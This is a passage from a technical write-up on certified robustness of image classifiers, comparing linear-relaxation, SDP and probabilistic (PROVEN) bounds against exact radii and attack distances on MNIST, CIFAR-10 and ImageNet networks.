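| CROWN with back-substituted ranges | 0.340 | 1.16 |
| Exact | 0.341 | 1.155 |

With back-substituted ranges, CROWN falls short of the exact radius by less than half a percent, and only because p becomes unstable at radii above 1/3. The factor of 1.59 therefore applies to interval bounds, not to fast methods in general. A trained image classifier has hundreds of unstable neurons, so errors in its bounds can accumulate far more.

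Tolerating the smaller risks that papers usually quote enlarges the radius even less. A risk of 1 in 1,000 adds 4.4% to the exact radius, and a risk of 1 in 10,000 adds only 1.4%. The area of the failing triangle grows with the square of the distance past the exact radius, so in this network, cutting the risk by a factor of 100 cuts the extra radius by roughly a factor of ten. These figures are for two inputs, and an image with hundreds of pixels can behave very differently.

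### Upper limits from attacks

On larger networks, where E is unknown, the distance of a successful attack divided by the certified radius is an upper bound on the relaxation gap.

An attack can badly overestimate E, as the small network shows. A simple gradient attack moves both inputs by the same amount, each in the direction that lowers the margin at the starting point. At (0, 1), r is inactive and the margin is 6 + d₁ + 6d₂, so the attack lowers both inputs, but the nearest failure requires raising x₁. Along the attack's path, r never becomes active, and the margin reaches zero only at a distance of 4, 11.7 times the exact radius.

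An attack that takes many small steps can still fail. Inside a ball of radius 0.4, one that starts at the centre gets stuck where p switches off, with the margin still at 3.3. Random starting points help, because about one in seven lies in the region where r is active, and from there the steps lead to the failing corner. Attacks on real networks face the same difficulty in many more dimensions.

### The gap on trained networks

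On the tiny MNIST networks with known exact radii, the best certified radius was less than half the exact one. Choosing better slopes could not have closed that gap. Solving a full linear program for every neuron gives the best bound possible when each neuron is enclosed separately in its triangle of lines, but on the two-layer network this raised Fast-Lin's radius by only 3%.

For larger networks, the attack distance has to replace the exact radius. This table combines results from the Fast-Lin and CROWN papers, which used the same 100 test images and randomly chosen rival classes. All radii are averages, measured in the l-infinity norm.

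| Network | Fast-Lin | CROWN | Smallest attack found | Attack distance divided by CROWN radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 layers of 1,024 | 0.0222 | 0.0258 | 0.1484 | 5.8 |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 | 0.0082 | 0.0100 | 0.1303 | 13.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers of 2,048 | 0.00090 | 0.00114 | 0.0187 | 16.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers of 1,024 | 0.00134 | 0.00169 | 0.0218 | 12.9 |

CROWN's choice of lower line increased the certified radius by 16% to 27% with little extra computation. The gain is useful but small compared with the remaining gap between the certified radius and the radius at which attacks succeed.

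Fast-Lin's radius appears to shrink sharply with depth. On MNIST, going from two to four layers of 1,024 neurons reduced it from 0.0308 to 0.0082, while the attack distance barely changed, from 0.129 to 0.130. The attack distance could hide a real loss of robustness if deeper networks are harder to attack. However, CLEVER, a separate estimate based on sampling how steeply the network's scores change, rose slightly, from 0.071 to 0.079. Although CLEVER gives no guarantee, its agreement with the attacks suggests that the bounds loosened while the networks lost little, if any, robustness. This supports Weng and colleagues' conjecture that linear bounds loosen as networks grow.

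Adversarial training raised Fast-Lin's certified radius from 0.022 to 0.173 on the three-layer MNIST network and from 0.008 to 0.112 on the four-layer one. Some of that increase probably comes from a more robust network, and some may come from tighter bounds. We can't tell how much each contributes without attack distances or exact radii for the same trained networks.

The evidence for tanh is similarly limited. Zhang and colleagues report a certified radius of 0.0118 for a tanh network with three layers of 1,024 neurons, less than half the 0.0258 for the ReLU network of the same size. The radius could be smaller because the tanh network has nearer failures or because straight lines fit its curved neurons less well.

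### Tighter bounds since 2018

Newer methods improve on CROWN. α-CROWN makes the slopes adjustable, and β-CROWN adds the constraints that come from splitting neurons, so it can be used inside branch and bound. GCP-CROWN adds cutting planes, which are extra linear constraints that rule out some impossible combinations of neuron values. The verifier α,β-CROWN combines adjustable slopes with branch and bound, so it can keep tightening its bounds until it runs out of time or memory.

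Marzari and colleagues compared α-CROWN's ranges for the ten class scores with exact ranges from a mixed-integer solver, using one perturbed image and an MNIST network with two layers of 1,024 neurons. By my calculation from their figures, α-CROWN's ranges were between 33% and 48% wider.

These percentages do not translate directly into a gap between radii. α-CROWN showed that the highest-scoring class stays at 36.4 or above and every other class at 14.9 or below throughout the tested ball, so the certified radius must be larger than that ball's radius. As the ball grows, more neurons become unstable and the bounds usually loosen, so the gap at the certified radius may be wider than these ranges suggest.

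All linear relaxations that enclose neurons one at a time can allow p and q to take values that are each possible alone but that no input produces together. Semidefinite programming (SDP) reduces this error by also tracking the products of pairs of variables. In a real network, all these products come from one set of values, so the table that contains them must be positive semidefinite. Enforcing this condition rules out many false combinations, but the table is very large. For an MNIST network with 784 inputs and 500 neurons, it has about 1.65 million entries.

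Maleki, Sadig and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*, propose a compromise that tracks only selected products. They favour unstable neurons that have a wide range and a strong influence on the margin. For each chosen pair, they require the square of the product to be no greater than the product of the two squares, a condition that true values always satisfy. This takes much less computation than imposing a condition on the whole table at once.

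They tested the methods on an MNIST network with one layer of 500 neurons, at radius 0.1. Their linear baseline uses the relaxation that Eric Wong and Zico Kolter published in 2018. With one choice of settings, this relaxation produces the same bounds as Fast-Lin.

| Method | Images certified | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| Linear relaxation | 12.31% | not reported |
| Selected products | 52.31% | 0.31 minutes |
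| SDP | 86.15% | 329 minutes |

A repeated gradient attack failed to change the classification of 90.00% of the images, so no sound method could certify more than that share. SDP therefore left at most 3.85% of the images undecided, while the linear relaxation left up to 77.69%. For about 74% of the images, the ball of radius 0.1 contains no failures, but the linear method could not show this.

The comparison may favor SDP because the network was trained with SDP bounds to encourage robustness. SDP also takes five and a half hours per image, which is too slow for testing a whole dataset. Maleki and colleagues reduced the average to 45 minutes by first trying faster methods on each rival class separately, then using SDP only for the classes those methods left unresolved. This still certified every image that SDP alone could certify.

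Their results on an ordinarily trained network with two hidden layers are more relevant to the published gains. The linear relaxation certified no images at radius 0.04, while tracking selected products certified 60% at radius 0.10. For those images, the exact radius is at least 0.10 and the linear certified radius is below 0.04, so the relaxation gap exceeds a factor of 2.5. This is close to the gaps of 2.4 and 2.8 measured with exact radii on the tiny MNIST networks from 2018.

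On networks trained to be easier to certify, the gap can almost disappear. One MNIST network in the same paper was trained with CROWN and interval bounds combined, at radius 0.1. At that radius, tracking selected products certified 94.33% of 300 images, α,β-CROWN certified 93.67%, and 94.67% survived the attack. The certified figures differ by two images, and α,β-CROWN ran on an older graphics card with a two-minute limit for each property, so this is not good evidence that either method is better. On a CIFAR-10 network trained in the same way, both methods certified 39.5% of images at radius 2/255, exactly the share that survived the attack. However, the training reduced accuracy, and the network correctly classified only 54% of unaltered photographs.

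Even then, the bounds are tight only near the radius used in training. At radius 0.15 on the same MNIST network, tracking selected products certified 8% of the images, while 32% survived the attack. α,β-CROWN ran out of memory. For the 24% that survived the attack but were not certified, neither a proof nor a failure was found, so a probabilistic certificate's advantage at this radius could come from the tolerated risk or from loose worst-case bounds.

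## Why rare failures can matter more in many dimensions

In the small network with two inputs, tolerating a risk of 1 in 10,000 enlarged the exact radius by only 1.4%. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and for a classifier that uses most of them, the same tolerance can make the radius several times larger. The simplest case is a linear margin, for which the worst-case and probabilistic radii both have short formulas.

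### A linear margin

Let m be the margin on the unaltered image and w_i the weight of pixel i. Changing the pixels by δ₁, …, δ_n changes the margin to

m + w₁δ₁ + … + w_nδ_n,

where each change lies between −ε and ε. As in CROWN's linear bound, the worst perturbation lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The exact worst-case radius is therefore

E = m / ‖w‖₁.

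Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, prove this formula and its counterparts for other norms.

Now suppose the changes are random, independent of each other and symmetric around zero. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for sums of independent bounded variables, limits the probability of failure to

exp(−m² / (2ε²‖w‖₂²)),

where ‖w‖₂ is the ordinary length of w. Setting this limit equal to the residual risk η and solving for ε gives a radius that is guaranteed to respect the risk:

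ε = m / (‖w‖₂ · √(2 ln(1/η))).

Weng and colleagues apply the same inequality to a linear lower bound on a network's margin. Dividing this radius by E gives the guaranteed gain from tolerance:

‖w‖₁ / (‖w‖₂ · √(2 ln(1/η))).

The margin m cancels out, so the gain depends only on the tolerated risk and on how evenly the weights are spread. If n pixels have equal weights, ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ is √n, its largest possible value.

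| Inputs with equal weight | Guaranteed gain, risk of 1 in 10,000 | Guaranteed gain, risk of 1 in a billion | Approximate gain for uniform noise, risk of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.7 |
| 784 (MNIST) | 6.5 | 4.3 | 13 |
| 3,072 (CIFAR-10) | 12.9 | 8.6 | 26 |

The last column treats the sum of many independent changes as normally distributed, which is a close approximation. Its values are about twice the guaranteed gain because Hoeffding's inequality must hold for all symmetric noise within the range, including noise that changes each pixel by either −ε or ε with equal probability. Uniform noise has a standard deviation smaller than that by a factor of √3.

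Anderson and Sojoudi measured some of this slack on linear classifiers with random weights and between 50 and 1,000 inputs. At a risk of 1 in 1,000, the radius they certified by sampling was about 1.6 times the radius from Hoeffding's inequality. The normal approximation predicts a factor of 2.1. Their factor was smaller because their method accepts a radius only if about 25,000 random draws include no failure, which usually requires a failure rate well below 1 in 1,000.

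### Why random noise does so little

Suppose there are 784 pixels, each with a weight of 1, and the radius is 0.1. In the worst case, every pixel moves the margin the same way, and the margin falls by 78.4. Under uniform noise, about half the pixels raise the margin and half lower it, so most of the effect cancels. The standard deviation of the total change is only 1.6, and the margin falls by more than 6.0 only once in 10,000 draws. The gain of 13 is the ratio of 78.4 to 6.0. The chance that all 784 pixels move in the harmful direction, by any amount, is about 1 in 10^236.

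The same cancellation explains why failures are so rare just beyond the exact radius. With two equally weighted inputs, failures fill an eighth of the ball at twice the exact radius. With 784 such inputs, they fill less than 1 part in 10^42, by Hoeffding's inequality.

The gain therefore shrinks slowly as the risk limit gets stricter. Cutting the tolerated risk by a factor of 100,000, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a billion, reduces the gain by only a third, because the risk enters the formula through the square root of a logarithm.

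The gain depends on how many pixels matter to the margin, so the raw size of the image can be misleading. If a single pixel carries all the weight, no noise cancels. Under uniform noise, a risk of 1 in 10,000 then enlarges the exact radius by only 0.02%, and Hoeffding's inequality gives a radius smaller than the exact one. With equal weights, the inequality improves the radius at this risk only when at least 19 pixels share the weight, or 42 at a risk of 1 in a billion. Real weights fall between these two extremes. Franceschi and colleagues show that if w points in a random direction, ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ is about 0.8√n when n is large, which would reduce the guaranteed gain for MNIST from 6.5 to 5.2.

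Equal weights give the largest possible gain for a linear margin, which is about 16 with 784 inputs, uniform noise and a risk of 1 in 1,000. Anderson and Sojoudi's ratio at that risk is 59, so if their network's margin were linear, loose worst-case bounds would have to account for a factor of at least 3.7. This is only a plausibility check, because the margin may be far from linear over a ball of radius 0.569. A factor of at least 3.7 is consistent with evidence from attacks that it is at most 14.

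### Noise that moves pixels together

The formula also assumes that the pixels change independently, which does not hold for a change in lighting. Suppose the noise shifts every pixel by the same random amount. If the weights are equal, the image behaves like a single pixel and the gain disappears. If the weights sum to zero, a shift of any size leaves the margin unchanged.

Partial correlation has a milder effect. If the pixels of an MNIST image shift together in 49 blocks of 4 by 4, there are 49 independent changes rather than 784. With equal weights, the guaranteed gain at a risk of 1 in 10,000 then falls from 6.5 to 1.6. A gain measured with independent pixel noise can therefore overstate the gain for blurred or patchy noise of the same size.

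Franceschi and colleagues cover correlation in general for Gaussian noise and Euclidean distance. For noise of a fixed overall size, the gain is of the order of ‖w‖₂ divided by the standard deviation of the change in the margin. This ratio is √n when the noise is independent and equally strong in every pixel, and it falls towards 1 as the noise concentrates in the direction to which the classifier is most sensitive.

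They tested a related case on VGG-19, a deep network that classifies photographs from the large ImageNet collection. They added noise only to nearly white pixels, so it was uneven across the image but independent from pixel to pixel. For a 15% failure rate, theory predicted a gain between √n/2 and 2√n. The average gains measured across 30,000 images roughly matched this range, but exceeded its upper limit for images with many white pixels. The researchers suggest that white pixels often belong to the background, in which case the direction of the noise is related to the direction that matters for classification. The experiment didn't test noise that moves neighbouring pixels together.

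### Several rival classes

The formula covers one rival class, but each digit has nine. The simplest safe method is to divide the tolerated risk equally among them. For a total risk of 1 in 10,000, each rival gets 1 in 90,000, and the guaranteed gain for 784 equal weights falls from 6.5 to 5.9. With the same 784 weights but 999 rivals, as in ImageNet, it falls to 4.9. The number of classes therefore matters much less than the number of pixels.

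A bigger loss can occur when different rivals determine the two radii. Suppose the nearest rival is 0.05 away and depends evenly on all 784 pixels, while a second rival is 0.06 away and depends on one pixel. Random noise hardly ever reaches the first rival at these distances, but it reaches the second soon after 0.06, so the gain is about 1.2. Experiments that choose one rival at random for each image, as Anderson and Sojoudi's do, can miss this effect.

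### Curved boundaries

A neural network's margin is not linear, so the decision boundary, where the margin is zero, can curve. This can make the gain larger or smaller than the linear formula predicts. Suppose everything outside a sphere around the image is misclassified. An l-infinity ball first reaches the sphere at its corners, while uniform noise from the ball is typically shorter than the distance to a corner by a factor of √3. The gain is therefore only about 1.7, however large the number of dimensions becomes. If the failures instead form a small isolated pocket close to the image, random noise will almost never hit it, and the gain can be much larger.

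Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, worked out how flat a boundary must be for the linear result to hold. They considered the Euclidean distance one must travel in a random direction before the class changes. For a flat boundary in n dimensions, this is typically of the order of √n times the distance to the nearest failure, because a random direction has only about 1/√n of its length perpendicular to the boundary.

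A short calculation shows roughly how flat the boundary must be. If the nearest failure is at distance r, a random perturbation has to travel about √n·r to reach the boundary, mostly parallel to it. Over that distance, a boundary that curves like a sphere of radius R departs from its flat approximation by about n·r²/(2R), which is small compared with r only if R is much larger than n·r/2. The theorem's condition is stricter, and for a random direction on MNIST it requires R to be at least 3,920 times r. The theorem shows only that this condition is sufficient, so the √n rule may also hold for more sharply curved boundaries.

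Their theorem assumes a smooth boundary, which ReLU networks don't have. Franceschi and colleagues instead require only that, near the image, the boundary lies between two parallel planes, at 1 − γ and 1 + γ times the distance of the nearest failure. The linear bounds then hold up to the same factors. However, the boundary has to stay between the planes over the whole region that the noise reaches, which extends on the order of √n times as far as the nearest failure.

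This is hard to check for a given network, so neither theory provides a certificate. Weng and colleagues also object that the bounds for uniform noise contain unspecified constants, which could be arbitrarily large or small. The theories are better read as predictions about trained networks, and several groups have tested them.

### Tests on trained networks

Fawzi and colleagues tested an intermediate case between random and worst-case noise. They picked k directions at random and looked for the smallest harmful perturbation that combines only those directions. Theory predicts a distance √(n/k) times the unrestricted one, or 10 times when k is 1% of n. Averaged over 1,000 images per network, the measured ratios were:

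| Network and dataset | Predicted ratio | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 10 | 10.5 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 11.0 |
| VGG-F, ImageNet | 10 | 10.4 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 10 | 10.4 |

The agreement is close on average, though the ratio for MNIST varied widely between images, with a standard deviation of 3.4. The experiment stopped at 1% of the directions, about eight for MNIST, so it did not test purely random noise. Its results also show that the protection fades quickly once the noise is slightly adversarial. On ImageNet, a search over just ten random directions reduces the factor from √n, about 400, to around 120.

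Franceschi and colleagues tested purely random noise, drawn uniformly from balls in several norms. They started with a linear classifier that separates the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, and found the radius at which 1.5% of perturbations caused an error. With a single fitted constant, they could predict this radius well in every norm they tried. The same constant also gave accurate predictions for VGG-19 on 200 photographs. They estimated the worst-case distance for VGG-19 with an attack, which can overestimate it, so the true gains may be somewhat larger.

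They also applied the prediction to quantization, which stores each pixel with fewer brightness levels and so adds rounding errors that resemble uniform noise. The theory predicted that most photographs would keep their label under very coarse quantization. In a test on 8,000 images, VGG-19's labels for most of them stayed the same even at 3 bits, or eight levels.

How the gain grows with the input dimension n also depends on how close the nearest failure is. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks* (2020) shows that for networks with random weights, the distance from an input to the nearest boundary is very likely to be at least on the order of 1/√n times the input's norm, ignoring logarithmic factors. Noise with the same norm as the input would then be at most about √n times as far away as the nearest failure, which is the same growth as in the linear case. Networks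 trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 were mostly consistent with the theory, but the proof covers only random networks.

### From errors in noise to the nearest failure

In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) reverse the linear argument, using the error rate in random noise to predict the distance to the nearest failure. If the boundary is flat and 1% of noisy copies of an image fail, the nearest failure is at a Euclidean distance of 2.33σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise in each input value. With σ = 0.1, that distance is 0.23 regardless of the number of input values, n. The typical length of the noise is σ√n, which is 0.17 for three input values but 5.54 for the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is then about 24 times as far from the original as the nearest failure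 is.

One test of the linear prediction measured the noise level at which 1% of noisy copies of each test image failed, and used a repeated gradient attack to look for the nearest failure. For most CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, the relationship between the two measurements was close to the prediction. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network deviated most. Its failures were further away than its error rate in noise implied, so tolerating a small risk increases its safe radius by less than the linear formula predicts. This makes sense because adversarial training raises the worst-case distance directly and improves resistance to noise less.

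An adversarially trained MNIST network did not follow the pattern. It withstood small worst-case changes far better than an ordinary network, but its accuracy in Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 was only 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for the ordinary network. It appears to have learned to treat each pixel as either black or white, so small changes have no effect and larger ones have a sudden effect. A linear margin is a poor model of such a network, and a gain measured on an ordinary MNIST network may not apply to it.

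One of Ford and colleagues' results, about images that already contain noise, needs no assumption about the boundary. If a share μ of noisy copies fail, then at least half of all noisy copies lie within σz of a failure, where z is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability μ. This follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. For σ = 0.1 and a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the distance is 0.37, compared with a typical noise length of 5.54 for CIFAR-10. Any classifier with this failure rate, however it was trained, therefore leaves at least half of its noisy inputs open to an attack much smaller than the noise. On five networks, the measured distances were close to the theoretical maximum.

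*How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) reports the same contrast across a range of standard datasets and models. The models withstood large random perturbations but not small attacks, which the paper attributes to the margin between typical images and the decision boundary. It also concludes that the number of random samples needed to find one failure in high dimensions can grow exponentially with n, even around an image that is highly vulnerable to attack.

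Failures are that rare only when the noise is not much larger than the exact radius. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on Gaussian noise and tested it at σ = 0.1. For about 40% of test images, at least 1 in 1,000 noisy copies failed. At that noise level, a few thousand random draws would be enough to find failures around many of the images, and a certificate with a residual risk below 1 in 1,000 would be false for that 40%.

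## PROVEN: probability bounds built on linear relaxations

For a linear margin, Hoeffding's inequality converts a tolerated risk into a radius. A neural network's margin isn't linear, but Fast-Lin and CROWN compute a linear lower bound on it that holds throughout the ball. PROVEN applies the inequality to that bound. Weng and colleagues released it as a preprint in 2018, and a revised version, published in 2019 at the machine learning conference ICML, claims much larger gains.

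### From a linear bound to a probability

Since the margin g(x) is at least CROWN's linear bound A·x + k everywhere in the ball, random noise causes a failure no more often than it pushes the linear function to zero or below:

P(g(X) ≤ 0) ≤ P(A·X + k ≤ 0).

Let μ = A·x₀ + k be the value of the linear function at the unperturbed image. If μ is positive, the Hoeffding formula for a linear margin applies, with μ as the margin and A as the weights:

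P(A·X + k ≤ 0) ≤ exp(−μ² / (2ε²‖A‖₂²)).

If μ is zero or negative, the inequality gives no guarantee. The two methods therefore apply different tests to the same linear function:

- CROWN certifies the ball if μ > ε‖A‖₁.
- PROVEN certifies it at residual risk η if μ ≥ ε‖A‖₂ · √(2 ln(1/η)).

For a risk of 1 in 10,000, the square root is 4.29. Suppose μ is 0.7 and each of the 784 pixels has a weight of 0.1 in a ball of radius 0.05 around an MNIST image. The worst perturbation lowers the linear function by 0.05 × 78.4 = 3.92, so CROWN can't certify the ball. The probability that random noise makes the function negative is at most exp(−12.5), or about 4 in a million, so PROVEN can certify the ball at a risk of 1 in 10,000.

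Like CROWN, PROVEN finds its radius by bisection. It adds very little work, because the worst-case method produces A and k anyway.

When the margin depends on too few inputs for Hoeffding's inequality to help, Weng and colleagues suggest calculating the distribution of the weighted sum directly, by combining the distributions of the individual inputs.

### Conditions on the noise

The Hoeffding form requires the noise in each pixel to be independent, symmetric around zero and never larger than ε, but it doesn't require a particular distribution. The guarantee covers one rival class at a time.

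Both versions of the paper describe the experimental noise as bounded by the worst-case radius, not by the larger radius that PROVEN certifies. That would make the results trivial, because noise within the worst-case radius can't cause a failure. The formula uses the larger radius, so the experiments presumably did too.

For Gaussian noise, the weighted sum is Gaussian, so no inequality is needed. If the noise has covariance matrix Σ, the linear function has variance σ² = AΣAᵀ, and the probability that it is negative equals the probability that a standard normal variable falls below −μ/σ. Keeping this risk to 1 in 10,000 requires μ to be at least 3.72σ. The formula also holds when the noise is correlated across pixels.

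Gaussian noise has no maximum, but the linear bound holds only inside the ball. Weng and colleagues therefore limit each pixel's standard deviation to a third of the radius, so that 99.7% of the noise stays within range. That percentage applies to each pixel separately. If the 784 pixels of an MNIST image vary independently, all of them stay within range only 12% of the time. All 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image do so in about one draw in 4,000. When any value falls outside the range, the linear function may lie above the true margin, so the Gaussian figures are not guarantees at 99.99% coverage. For MNIST, the radius would have to be about 5.4 standard deviations to keep the probability of leaving the ball below half of the tolerated risk.

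For the same ε, the Gaussian noise is also weaker than the uniform noise. Its standard deviation is ε/3, compared with ε/√3 for uniform noise, which helps explain why the Gaussian gains are larger.

### Results in the 2018 preprint

The experiments used networks already trained for the Fast-Lin and CROWN papers. These are the preprint's results for bounded independent noise, with CROWN as the worst-case method. Each radius is an average over 10 randomly chosen test images.

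| Network | Worst-case radius | PROVEN, 99.99% coverage | Reported gain | PROVEN, 5% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ReLU, 2 layers of 20 | 0.02746 | 0.04912 | 78.9% | 0.05307 |
| MNIST, ReLU, 3 layers of 20 | 0.02236 | 0.03828 | 71.2% | 0.04009 |
| MNIST, ReLU, 2 layers of 1,024 | 0.03158 | 0.05560 | 76.1% | 0.05818 |
| MNIST, ReLU, 3 layers of 1,024 | 0.02397 | 0.03524 | 47.1% | 0.03601 |
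| MNIST, ReLU, 4 layers of 1,024 | 0.00962 | 0.01288 | 33.9% | 0.01295 |
| CIFAR-10, ReLU, 5 layers of 2,048 | 0.00228 | 0.00264 | 15.8% | 0.00265 |
| CIFAR-10, ReLU, 7 layers of 1,024 | 0.00189 | 0.00209 | 10.6% | 0.00210 |
| MNIST, tanh, 2 layers of 1,024 | 0.02232 | 0.02915 | 30.6% | 0.03033 |
| MNIST, tanh, 3 layers of 1,024 | 0.01121 | 0.01360 | 21.3% | 0.01381 |
| MNIST, tanh, 4 layers of 1,024 | 0.00682 | 0.00745 | 9.2% | 0.00751 |
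| CIFAR-10, tanh, 5 layers of 2,048 | 0.00081 | 0.00085 | 4.9% | 0.00085 |

Ten images is a small sample, so Weng and colleagues repeated the experiment on some of the networks, drawing 100 random samples each of 10, 50 and 100 images. For the ReLU network with three layers of 1,024 neurons, the average gain was about 44.7% at every sample size. For the tanh network of the same size, it was 15.2%, against 21.3% in the main table. Across the 10-image samples, the standard deviation for the tanh network was 2.7 percentage points, so the main table's figure comes from an unusually favourable sample. The preprint reports no repeated sampling for the other tanh networks.

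### Where the ICML version's 250% comes from

The ICML abstract reports certificates up to 3.5 times as large as the worst-case ones, which the introduction describes as a 250% improvement. The formula and the results for the networks in the table above didn't change. Weng and colleagues added convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. Their worst-case baseline for these networks was CNN-Cert, which extends linear bounds to convolutional layers. They averaged the radii over 100 images.

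| Network (ICML version) | Worst-case radius | PROVEN, 99.99% coverage | Ratio | PROVEN, 5% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 convolutional layers, arctan | 0.03747 | 0.13114 | 3.50 | 0.23028 |
| MNIST, 2 convolutional layers, tanh | 0.03310 | 0.09987 | 3.02 | 0.15981 |
| MNIST, 2 convolutional layers, ReLU | 0.04565 | 0.06367 | 1.39 | 0.07181 |
| MNIST, residual network, ReLU | 0.01751 | 0.01827 | 1.04 | 0.01881 |
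| TinyImageNet, 7 convolutional layers, ReLU | 0.07245 | 0.07367 | 1.02 | 0.07370 |

The 250% figure comes from a single shallow network with arctan neurons, which have an activation curve similar to tanh. Across all 15 convolutional networks in the ICML version, the median ratio is 1.4.

Gaussian noise produced larger ratios, including 5.4 for the arctan network and 6.9 for an adversarially trained tanh network, though both depend on the three-sigma rule. The 6.9 ratio corresponds to a radius of 0.89 when the full brightness range is 1, so the noise could turn a nearly black pixel nearly white. Correlated Gaussian noise gave almost the same radii as independent noise (0.20091 and 0.20094 for the arctan network). Either the correlations were weak or they were largely unrelated to the directions in which the networks are sensitive, so these results don't show that the gain holds under strong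 correlation.

### Why gains shrink with depth

For a linear margin that depends equally on all 784 pixels, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees a gain of 6.5 at a risk of 1 in 10,000. PROVEN achieves at most 1.8 on the fully connected networks. Uneven weights explain part of the shortfall, but the results at lower coverage suggest another cause.

PROVEN requires μ to be at least 4.29ε‖A‖₂ at 99.99% coverage, but only 0.32ε‖A‖₂ at 5% coverage. With the lower coverage, the radius would grow more than thirteenfold if A and μ stayed fixed, but it grows by 0.5% on the ReLU network with four layers of 1,024 neurons.

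A and μ change as the ball grows, because the lines that enclose each neuron depend on the range of its input. Zhang and colleagues note for CROWN that a larger ball changes those ranges, and therefore the slopes and intercepts throughout the network. The linear function can then fall further below the margin, even at the unperturbed image.

The two-input network used earlier to compare fast methods shows this effect. Its margin at the original input is 6. With interval ranges for the neurons, CROWN's linear function also equals 6 at that input when the radius is 0.15. At the same input, the function's value drops to 3.5 when the radius is 0.25 and to 2.2 when it is 0.3.

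At the radius where μ reaches zero, symmetric noise makes the linear function zero or negative at least half the time, however small the network's actual risk is. This radius is therefore an upper limit for every tolerance below 50%. PROVEN's radius at 5% coverage is close to this limit because μ is already small there. On the deeper networks, the radius at 99.99% coverage is also almost at the limit, so tolerating more failures barely increases the radius.

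This loosening builds up from layer to layer, so in a deeper network μ collapses sooner after the worst-case radius. Weng and colleagues suggest in the ICML version that the variance also increases with depth. The preprint's ReLU and tanh results fit this pattern, but its sigmoid results don't, with gains of 18.0%, 23.7% and 22.1% for two, three and four layers.

Comparing linear bounds on the same network gives stronger evidence. When Fast-Lin replaces CROWN, the preprint's gain falls from 33.9% to 2.1% on the four-layer ReLU network and from 47.1% to 8.2% on the three-layer one. A network's true failure rate under random noise doesn't depend on the bounding method, so most of the difference in gain must come from how quickly each bound loosens.

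A better worst-case method thus raised the reported gain. If the probabilistic radius were exact, a better method would lower the ratio of the probabilistic radius to the worst-case radius. But PROVEN's radius is only a lower bound on the risk-tolerant radius, and it relies on the same linear function as its worst-case baseline. Improving that function increases both radii, and here the probabilistic radius grew by a larger factor.

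### Comparison with the exact radius

The preprint attributes its largest gain, 78.9%, to giving up 0.01% confidence. The gain would come from tolerating risk only if PROVEN's radius exceeded the exact worst-case radius. PROVEN's radius falls short of that with Fast-Lin and also with CROWN, which gives larger radii. The CROWN-based radii are only 63% and 56% of Reluplex's average exact radii on the two-layer and three-layer networks with 20 neurons per layer.

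The earlier rough correction for the difference in test images lowers the exact values to about 0.068 and 0.063, still well above PROVEN's 0.049 and 0.038.

Even at 5% coverage, PROVEN's radii are only 0.0531 and 0.0401, so a ball certified while allowing 95% of perturbations to fail typically contains no failures. Individual images may be exceptions, since only averages are available. The certificates are correct, but on these networks the reported gain comes from recovering part of the relaxation gap.

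No exact radii are available for the larger fully connected networks, but estimates suggest that PROVEN's radii stop short of the first failure there too. For the ReLU networks with two, three and four layers of 1,024 neurons, PROVEN's radii are 0.056, 0.035 and 0.013, while CLEVER's sampling-based estimates of the worst-case radius are all above 0.07. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* reports that CLEVER underestimated the average exact radius on both small networks, giving 0.043 and 0.039. If CLEVER also underestimates it on the larger networks, the exact radii there are larger than PROVEN's.

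The convolutional networks are harder to judge, because the ICML version gives neither exact radii nor the distances of the nearest adversarial examples. The arctan network's ratio of 3.5 is below the 6.5 that tolerance can produce for a linear margin, so the gain could come partly or wholly from tolerating risk, or entirely from loose worst-case bounds.

The ICML version reports attacks with random noise, using up to 300,000 samples. Its success rates of up to 100% are shares of images, not of noisy samples, and an image apparently counted if even one sample was misclassified. On the arctan network, uniform noise of up to 0.20 per pixel succeeded for 22% of images. If every image received all 300,000 samples, the attack would almost certainly have found a misclassification wherever the failure rate was at least 1 in 10,000. The true risk-tolerant radius is then probably above 0.20 for most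 images, compared with PROVEN's average of 0.131.

This inference needs caution because some of the reported success rates are hard to reconcile. Stronger noise should generally cause more failures, but increasing the noise to 0.25 reduced the success rate on the arctan network to 7%, and increasing it from 0.25 to 0.30 reduced the rate on the two-layer tanh network from 91% to 35%. The paper doesn't explain these drops.

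### Bernstein's inequality in place of Hoeffding's

Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the noise and ignores its variance. Li, Song and Li (2026), in *SimCert*, replace it with Bernstein's inequality, which uses both. For a variable with variance σ² that never differs from its mean by more than M, the probability of exceeding the mean by t or more is at most

exp(−t² / (2σ² + 2Mt/3)).

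SimCert bounds the probability that the outputs of a network and a compressed copy differ by more than a chosen threshold, rather than certifying classifications. The copy is made by storing the weights with less precision or by removing neurons. SimCert bounds the difference between the two outputs with linear functions of the input, then applies the inequality to those functions.

In the paper's one-dimensional example, the input x is uniform between −1 and 1, and the output difference lies between 0.09x − 0.45 and 0.03x + 0.40. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that the difference stays within 0.5 with probability at least 0.139, and Bernstein's guarantees at least 0.236. Both are far below 0.778, the best guarantee possible from the two lines. The upper line never exceeds 0.43, and the lower line stays above −0.5 whenever x is above −0.556, which has probability 0.778.

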